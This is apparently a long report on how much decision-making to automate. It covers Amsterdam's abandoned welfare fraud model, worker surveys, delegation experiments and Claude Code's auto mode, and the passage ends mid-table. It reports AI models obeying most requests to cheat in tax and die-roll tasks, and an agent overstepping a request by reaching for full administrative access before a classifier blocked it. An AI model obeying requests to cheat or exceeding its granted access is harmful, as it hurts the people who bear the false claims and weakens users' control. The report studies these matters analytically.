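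Organisations must also fit the new assessment together with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. National authorities can add to the list of uses that need a data protection assessment, and *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* describes the resulting rules across the EU as fragmented. Article 27 lets organisations build on their data protection assessments, but they still need staff who understand discrimination and social security as well as privacy.

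### Asking people what they value first

Both questionnaires begin with a system that somebody has already proposed. IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, starts earlier, with a process for finding out what people value before engineers write a system's requirements.

The project team first describes how people might use the system and whom it would affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, about the good and harm the system might do, its effect on people's character, and the duties it might breach. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, respectively. The team groups the answers into values, ranks them, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace back to a particular value.

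The standard draws on value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. The approach pays particular attention to indirect stakeholders, the people a system affects who don't use it. *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), by Friedman and colleagues, documents a use of the approach that predates the standard. The researchers pointed a camera at a university plaza and showed the live picture on a large screen in an office, as a substitute for a window. They surveyed 750 people who walked through the plaza and interviewed another 120. Many thought they should have some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men were concerned about the camera.

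A team that had asked only the office workers might have recorded a pleasant view and no complaints. Canada's tool includes a question about whom the department consulted, but the department's staff answer the questions about impact on everyone else's behalf. If the carers' department followed IEEE 7000, it might learn that a quick decision matters less to carers than not having to prove every few months that a dying parent is still ill. The engineers could then write software that renews payments automatically and never refuses one. A points system would not lead them to this design, because it only scores a design they already have.

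This work takes months and needs people who can run interviews well. The carers with the least free time are the hardest to reach, so those who take part may not be typical. Their values will also conflict. Some carers may want the department to check less, while others resent neighbours who claim without caring for anyone. The standard helps a team record how it ranked such values, but the organisation that pays for the system still strongly influences the ranking. The standard is also less helpful to a department that buys finished software, because the supplier has already written the requirements.

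A department could combine the three methods by interviewing carers before designing the software, describing the harms to particular groups once it had a proposal, and using a score to set the minimum level of human involvement. These methods would still rely on predictions about how the software will behave. To find out how many carers it wrongly refuses, the department would have to run it on real applications while officials made the actual decisions, and be willing to abandon it if the results were bad, as Amsterdam did with a model for detecting welfare fraud.

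## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, tested and dropped

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city tested it on past applications, corrected a bias against migrants, ran it on new applications for a few months in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project because officials gave access to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and gave them the totals.

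The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check's designers wanted to show that a city could look for incorrect claims without repeating those mistakes.

### What the model did and what staff still decided

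Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department. The model was meant to take over that first selection. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, sets out the new procedure:

1. The model labels an application as worth investigating or not.
2. An enforcement officer checks whether a labelled application really needs an investigation.
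3. If it does, a second enforcement officer investigates and gives advice.
4. An official in the income department decides whether to pay the benefit.

The income department could also forward an application that the model had not labelled. Because nobody lost a benefit on the basis of a score alone, the city described the system as advice rather than automated decision-making. It also trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

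A flag could still do harm. Investigators could demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments might also be late in the meantime. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, who said the city had "wrongly harassed" these people. Officials hoped Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations and that a larger share of them would find a real problem. They projected it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

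The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about the applicant. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's savings or previous addresses raised the score. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

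The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that such records contain the biases of the people who made them. If investigators had been harsher on one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Amsterdam wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, according to TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), but the city still had to choose what to measure. The table gives the results for the first version of Smart Check, as reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

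| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the third measure, because its flags were wrong more often for them, and against all other applicants by the other three measures.

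The city chose the second measure, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the third as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it made the bias look smaller than it was for honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged when measured across the whole group, and 70% more likely when counting only people who did not need investigating.

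A model cannot usually satisfy all these measures at once. Let b be the share of a group whose applications need investigating, h the share of those that the model catches, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. Then:

share of the group wrongly flagged = b × h × d / (1 − d)

In the data behind the table, b is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the model caught the same share of problems in both groups and its flags were equally reliable for both, it would still wrongly flag a larger share of the non-Dutch group. Unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly, the city could equalise wrongful flags only by accepting a difference in h or d. Part of the difference in b may not have been real, since it came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

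### The bias that came back reversed

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked which applicants its own caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. After finding a bias against people with non-Western nationalities, the data scientists "reweighted" the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to the rest. They did the opposite among applications that had not needed it. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data.

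| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western ones almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants | Gap remained |
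| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

Before the pilot, the reweighted model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, the city ran it on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than non-parents. The city had not checked how the model treated parents, and reweighting had widened the gap.

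The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the applications in its training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 44% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 26% of the others, as the first version did with Dutch applicants. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it makes about 220 correct flags and 130 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 31 correct flags and about 240 wrong ones. The pilot's results were less extreme, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have changed.

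The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman.

It is also unclear how directly the city could compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot. If so, the comparison relied on figures from an earlier period.

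### The recipients' objection and the officials' reply

Amsterdam's Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates, and advises the city on welfare. Officials first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the members wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. Their criticism led the city to use fewer pieces of information and to drop age. The Participation Council still asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

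Reducing the model's bias could not have answered that objection, because a model that treated men and women equally would still have scored every applicant to find a few dishonest ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to judging people by data on past behaviour at all. He also doubted that the technical fix for bias would work, because a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

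Officials replied that caseworkers already looked for suspicious applications and did it unfairly. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, hoped the model would remove bias from the system. The 3% figure is also less decisive than it looks, because it counts against any heavy use of investigations, including by caseworkers, and because officials wanted to catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. A mistake found later can leave a recipient in debt.

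The pilot settled much of the factual dispute. Officials had predicted that the model would lead to fewer investigations, flag cases more accurately and spread errors evenly, and on the available evidence they were wrong about all three. But no pilot could have shown which fairness measure mattered most, or whether the hope of preventing some debts and fraud justified scoring everyone.

Deciding whether to continue testing required both evidence and a value judgement. De Koning wanted to test for about another 12 months because the team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. More data would have reduced the uncertainty about gaps such as the one between men and women. But applicants would have risked more needless investigations, and someone had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. The city could have partly avoided this dilemma by repeating its earlier, consequence-free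 test on fresh applications before any flag led to a real investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

### When is it legitimate to automate such a decision?

In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that before asking whether a system treats groups equally, we should ask whether an organisation is justified in using it at all. They treat this question of legitimacy as separate from bias, and their answer depends on which of three kinds of automation the organisation uses.

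- **Automating an existing rule.** People have already written down how to decide, and programmers turn the rule into software. In October 2023 the City of Amsterdam (2023) defended its use of algorithms with a simple example, cars that check whether drivers have paid for parking. The main dangers are that the rule is bad, that programmers translate it wrongly, or that nobody can make an exception. Robodebt belongs here.
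- **Imitating human judgement.** A model learns from past decisions that people made without a full written rule. It may copy their prejudices, and it may reach similar results for reasons they would reject.
- **Predicting an outcome.** A model learns which characteristics go with an outcome that the organisation cares about, and the organisation bases its decisions on the prediction. Here the outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real aim, and people may face consequences because of facts that have nothing to do with their conduct.

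Smart Check was supposed to predict which applications contained serious problems, but it learned what counted as a problem from investigators' judgements. It was therefore partly predicting and partly imitating, and had the weaknesses of both. A third address on file might well be associated with errors, but it doesn't show that a particular applicant has made one, and applicants can't change where they used to live.

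Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan went further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them on that basis. They examined eight such systems and found that the same seven problems applied to each:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
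2. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they care about.
3. The training data seldom matches the people on whom the system is used.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Technical adjustments do not cure unequal performance between groups.
6. A proper chance to contest decisions uses up much of the promised efficiency.
7. People change their behaviour in response to the system.

They concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is.

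Amsterdam's experience fits several of these criticisms. The labels were subjective, the training data did not resemble ordinary applications, and the effect of the reweighting did not last. Three officials might handle a flagged application, which shows how human safeguards take up the time that automation was supposed to save.

The fourth criticism applies less well to Smart Check, which estimated whether an existing application contained a problem that an investigator could then check. It did not have to predict what anyone would do. A defender could therefore argue that welfare screening is easier to justify than, say, jailing someone because a model predicts that he will commit a crime.

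### The caseworkers who kept the job

A city that rejects a model keeps its existing practice, which may never have been tested, and this is a difficult objection for critics of Smart Check to answer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, since their selections had biases too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Wang and colleagues' burden of proof can create this double standard if a city applies it only to new software.

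Amsterdam tested its existing practice too, but mainly as a baseline for the model. Elected councillors had asked about bias in the handling of welfare applications well before the pilot, as a letter from the City of Amsterdam (2020) records. The city later promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation in June 2025. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said that the Participation Council had always said so.

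The reply strongly supports testing caseworkers, but it gives little reason to have kept Smart Check. The model flagged more people with about the same accuracy, so keeping it would probably have meant more needless investigations. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, the same groups that caseworkers had treated worse. The city could also have raised the threshold for an investigation or selected some applications at random.

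The trial cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The total is less than three months of the savings officials had projected, a small price for learning that the projection was unreliable. It doesn't account for the harm to applicants who were investigated needlessly during the pilot, or for other uses of the money, such as hiring people to talk to residents in person, which councillor Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague. The city did avoid putting every future applicant through a model that did not work, though nobody can say how many wrongful investigations that prevented.

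The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study's call for governments to involve vulnerable groups in developing such systems. Amsterdam did involve them, but gave them no power to stop the project. Elected councillors had little more influence. They learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and IJmker said they were "being informed", not asked to vote.

If the city had begun in 2019 with the Participation Council's question, elected councillors could have debated whether to profile welfare applicants before anyone built a model. The city could also have examined its caseworkers first, because it needed only the results of past investigations to count the people they wrongly flagged. That might have led to better training, fewer investigations, or a different algorithm, such as the one de Zwart suggested, which would look for people entitled to welfare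 who have not applied.

The city would probably have done the work in a different order, but the outcome might have been the same. Councillors could have approved profiling in principle, and the city would still have needed a trial to learn that Smart Check performed badly. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have supported the model, whatever the evidence. Even if he was right, its 15 members could not speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Some of them might have preferred a well-tested model to a suspicious caseworker.

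## Surveys and experiments on which tasks people would hand over

Amsterdam consulted a small council about Smart Check. Some researchers propose directly asking a larger number of the people affected by automation, before anyone builds a system, how much of a task they want a machine to do. Their surveys show which tasks people would gladly give up and which they want to keep. Whether the answers should decide the level of automation is a separate question.

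### The Human Agency Scale

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers about tasks from their own jobs. They took the tasks from a US Department of Labor database, keeping only those done on a computer. To compare the answers, they devised the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much human involvement a task needs. A higher number means more work for the person, the opposite of Sheridan's ten levels.

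One task in the database belongs to credit analysts, who study financial records to judge how risky a loan would be. The table paraphrases the five levels and adds hypothetical examples for this task.

| Level | Role of the person | The credit analyst's task |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI does the task alone | Software reads the accounts and rates the risk |
| H2 | Gives a little input so that the AI performs at its best | The analyst answers one query about an unusual deposit |
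| H3 | Works as an equal partner, and the pair do better than either alone | Software analyses the accounts, and the analyst questions the borrower about her plans |
| H4 | Gives input without which the AI cannot complete the task | Software cannot rate the loan until the analyst decides how to treat irregular income |
| H5 | Stays involved throughout, because the AI cannot function otherwise | The analyst makes the assessment and directs the software at every step |

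If the borrower is the plumber whose credit file contains another woman's debts, the mistake will probably go unnoticed at H1 unless the software can detect it. At H3, the analyst might hear about it when she questions the plumber. But the scale does not determine who has final authority. A bank could let the analyst at H2 overrule the software, or use her answer about the deposit and ignore her opinion of the loan.

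The right level also depends on whether the bank wants only an accurate prediction or also wants to give the plumber a chance to be heard. Shao and colleagues warn that higher levels are not inherently better and that different levels suit different tasks.

### What workers want and what experts think possible

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Participants first talked about their work in a recorded interview, and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 AI experts judged what current systems could do.

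For 46.1% of the tasks, the workers' average rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. The enthusiasm was mostly mild, since only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more. It also varied between fields, and in arts, design and media only 17.1% of tasks had a positive average. The average for any one task is uncertain because the mean number of ratings per task was at most about eight.

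Workers and experts chose the same level on the Human Agency Scale for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts for 47.5%, and experts chose the higher level for the remaining 25.6%. Workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership, which was the top choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' choices "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. An analyst who loves her work should answer H1 if she thinks software could do it alone, while one who wants to be rid of the task should answer H4 if she distrusts the software. Part of the gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do, not about what it should do. The experts knew more about the technology and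 the workers knew more about the jobs, and even the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

Shao and colleagues sorted tasks by whether workers wanted them automated and whether experts thought AI could do them. They then used a language model to match the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a Californian start-up investor. Of the matches, 41.0% were with tasks that workers did not particularly want automated. Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch, but they also report that the number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the groups. Investors seem to have given little thought to workers' wishes, rather than investing against them. The count also gives large and small companies equal weight.

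### Objections that better performance would remove

A worker may oppose automation because the machine makes mistakes, or because she thinks a machine should not do the job at all. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate these objections in *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated their support for automating an occupation with today's AI, then again while imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

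| | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Majority support for automation with current AI | 30% |
| Majority support if AI performed better and cost less | 58% |
| Off-limits on moral grounds, however well AI performed | 12% |

The second rating works as a test of the participant's reasons. Someone who opposes tax-preparation software because it makes errors has an empirical objection, and should drop it if she accepts that the errors have gone. A developer can answer her with better software and a fair test. Someone who thinks that only a human being should hear a confession has a normative objection, like Heyns's dignity objection to autonomous weapons. A lower error rate gives her no reason to change her mind, so the developer has to offer a moral argument or not automate the job.

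Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong in itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces their abstract, lists the extremes, from clergy (5.91) and childcare workers (5.86) to file clerks (2.17). Administrative law judges and hearing officers, who decide disputes between citizens and government agencies, scored 5.62. Many people therefore seem to share the intuition behind a right to a human decision, at least for appeals.

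Friis and Riley conclude that resistance to AI in most occupations comes from doubts about performance, but their figures support a more cautious reading. About 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation at first. Describing the AI as better and cheaper won a majority for two-fifths of these, or 28% of all occupations. Another 12% of all occupations were considered morally off-limits. The remaining 30% or so were not, but they still lacked majority support, although support for automating them may have risen. Because the description changed performance and cost together, the results can't show how much each mattered.

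Some objections fit neither category neatly. A participant might oppose automating shop work because cashiers would lose their wages. That is a prediction about consequences, but better software would make it more likely to come true. Another participant might not believe the imagined AI is possible and keep answering about existing AI. For clergy, it is hard to say what better performance would be, so people who reject the scenario may be disputing the standard of performance as well as the machine's ability to meet it.

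Other researchers separate the two kinds of objection differently. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) classifies people's written explanations by whether they weigh costs and benefits or appeal to rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with statements such as the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People asked for their reasons can mention concerns the researchers did not think of, but they may also give a respectable reason in place of the real one.

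### How much the AI does, who leads and who checks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended the question beyond paid work. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, with 45 scenarios from nine areas of life: the household, work, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each person judged one scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

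Participants rated, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Almost a third of the answers on mental health were "none", but a tenth were "the entire amount". The average does not show this disagreement, and a service designed for the average person might suit neither group.

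Wheeler and colleagues then looked for factors that went with a wish to delegate more, holding the others constant:

- Trust in the AI had the strongest association. Each extra point on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation.
- People who wanted the AI to take a leading role, had used AI for the same task before, or expected to save money also tended to delegate more.
- People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling tended to delegate less.
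- Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the other factors were in the calculation.

These are associations, so they do not show that making people trust an AI would lead them to delegate more. Someone who uses AI to plan trips may like it because she has used it, or may have started using it because she liked the idea.

People judge the parts of delegation separately, which is useful for designers to know. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task the AI should do, how far it should lead, and how much collaboration the task needed. People who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do significantly less of it. When people described what they wanted in their own words, they also combined arrangements that a single scale would separate. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".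 That AI would do nearly all the work, but the person would make the final decision, as at level 5 of Sheridan's scale.

About a quarter of the written answers asked the AI both to help and to carry out work itself. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override the AI's work. The other 91.2% may still want that right, because the question was how they would like the AI to perform the task, and many people may not have thought to mention approval. A designer who took their silence as consent would repeat the assumption behind the airline's level 6 app.

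The sample was also friendly to AI. About 62% of participants had a positive attitude to it, whereas half of US adults in a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People who avoid AI could not take part, though they may be the most affected if a clinic or bank stops offering a person to talk to.

### How the way of giving instructions changes what people ask for

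Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that delegating a task can change what people want done, whereas surveys of this kind treat a task as the same whoever does it. In their first experiment, 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to use a machine, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

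| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were much the same.

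Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. A participant who writes a rule that turns every 2 into a 6 has to spell out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and avoid admitting to herself that she has asked it to cheat. The 15% figure calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would usually have looked dishonest. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. Because the sums at stake were tiny, the experiment is better evidence that the method of instruction affects cheating than of how often people would cheat over a salary.

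A preference survey would miss this effect. Suppose a company asks its staff how much of their expenses paperwork they would like AI to do, and everyone answers "all of it". The company could then buy software that applies rules the employee writes, or software with a setting for the largest refund. Both do the whole task, so both match the survey, but the experiment suggests that the second would lead to more false claims. Employees might not foresee their own dishonesty, and few would admit it on a questionnaire. The survey also leaves out whoever pays for the false claims.

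Later experiments compared human and AI agents that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four AI models carried out about 60% of such requests in a tax evasion task and about 95% in the die-roll task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The models cheated least when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating.

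An employer who replaces an assistant with software may lose someone who would have refused a dishonest order. Job descriptions rarely mention this willingness to refuse, and surveys that divide work into tasks leave it out. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. They also suggest keeping the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

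### From "people prefer it" to "it should be so"

The argument for letting preferences set the level of automation has a simple form:

1. Most of the people affected prefer a certain level of automation for a task.
2. Whoever designs the system should choose the level that most of the people affected prefer.
3. The designer should therefore choose that level.

A survey can support only the first premise. The second is normative, and it is open to objection even if every participant answers honestly.

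People may have adapted their preferences to bad circumstances, a problem the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers gave stress as a reason in about a quarter of the answers that favoured automation. A nurse who wants software to write her patient notes because she has forty patients may really want fewer patients. If the hospital automates the notes and then gives her fifty, it has followed her stated preference and made her job worse. Dismissing every preference as adaptive would be insulting, since people know a lot about their own work. A fairer test is to ask the nurse what she would want if the hospital were properly staffed.

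Workers and customers may also want different things. Credit analysts might prefer an equal partnership with AI because it keeps their work interesting and their jobs secure, while borrowers might prefer whichever arrangement makes fewer mistakes. In another article, the Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that resistance can arise when AI shifts knowledge, bargaining power or control over the work. Workers have a legitimate interest in these things, but that doesn't show that a human analyst serves borrowers better, and a borrower's wish for a cheap loan doesn't determine what the bank owes its staff.

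A majority may prefer a system whose harms fall on other people. Most residents of Amsterdam do not receive welfare, so a citywide survey might well have favoured scoring every applicant for signs of fraud. Acting on the public's moral objections can also affect groups unequally. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people wanted to protect from AI tended to pay more and to employ disproportionate numbers of White workers and women. A government that protected only those jobs would leave many lower-paid workers exposed, even if nobody in the survey intended that result.

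People's choices about using AI also differ from their survey answers. In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations and offered the prospect of a longer contract. The workers followed the AI less when their evaluator could see that they relied on it, and their work got worse. Their behaviour reflected a fear of looking bad as well as their opinion of the AI. They might therefore have expressed more enthusiasm in an anonymous survey than in one run by their employer. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have held back because they feared for their jobs.

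Actual use is also an imperfect guide to which tasks people would hand over. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the Claude chatbot in a sample from December 2024 and January 2025, which they take as a sign that usage lags behind what workers need. But the figure means little without knowing how many people work in those occupations and whether their employers allow chatbots. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment that combines stated views with actual behaviour. Participants say how much better, fairer or cheaper an AI judge or autonomous weapon would have to be before they accepted it, and then make a donation decision with real money. For tasks that people already delegate, researchers can observe the choice directly, such as when software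 developers decide which of an AI agent's actions to approve.

### The democratic reply

A defender of the proposal can accept these objections and still think that the people affected should help set the level. If workers, customers and citizens have no say, the company or department that pays for the system will set it according to its own preferences, which can also be adaptive, self-interested or unfair. On this view, people are entitled to a share in these decisions because they have to live with the results, even if they are sometimes wrong.

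Surveys should inform decisions about automation without making them. A bank's staff, for example, could negotiate which parts of the analysis they keep, while the law guaranteed every borrower a hearing whatever the staff preferred. Democracies do not usually treat raw preferences as final either. Citizens hear arguments, courts protect minorities, and a later vote can reverse a mistake. Many decisions need no vote because individuals can choose for themselves. One traveller can let an AI book her flights while another books his own, but a benefits office has to choose one procedure for everybody.

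Having a say in how automation is used may matter less to workers than its defenders expect. In an experiment reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, but the prospect of more input into how employers used it had no significant effect. Workers may have learned to expect little from being consulted, or they may care more about sharing the gains. The result concerns only their attitudes, and workers can be entitled to a say even if having one doesn't make them like the outcome.

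Deciding who counts as affected is harder. A survey of car owners would have left out Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road when a self-driving test car killed her, and a survey of credit analysts leaves out a plumber who applies for a loan. Voting cannot settle this at the start, because someone must first decide who may vote. A designer can at least ask the people whom each kind of error would harm before asking those who would benefit from the savings.

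People who answer a survey also have less power than Amsterdam's council did, because they cannot question the designers, see what happens to their answers or object to the finished system. A company that wants to cite a survey as evidence that people agreed to its system should decide beforehand which results would make it change the level of automation, and publish that commitment with the questions.

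## The approval setting of an AI coding agent

Software developers who use an AI coding agent have to decide how many of its actions to approve themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, it needed the developer's approval by default before each edit or command. It now starts in "auto mode", in which an automated check determines which actions may go ahead. Anthropic defends the change partly by citing an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

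### From asking first to an automated check

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still called asking for approval before every file write and command "a safe default". Auto mode was then an optional preview for teams, and an administrator had to enable it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoided the requests by turning off all permission checks.

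On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps the following week. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive runs and the configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

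The check is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval.

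The classifier's settings trade off missed dangers against false alarms. It works in two stages, and gu-log (2026), a blog, gives Anthropic's test results from March. On 10,000 real actions, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with both. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then by the expected-cost formula the second stage is worth adding unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes a minute, 780 of them waste 13 hours, so the second stage is worth adding if a miss would lose a morning's work, but not if it would lose a company's customer database. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

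### The user's role under each default

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a weak one can work alone on simple tasks. The paper defines five levels by the user's role. The table adds hypothetical examples for a developer who wants to speed up a shop's checkout page.

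| Level | User's role | What the user does | The checkout page |
|---|---|---|---|
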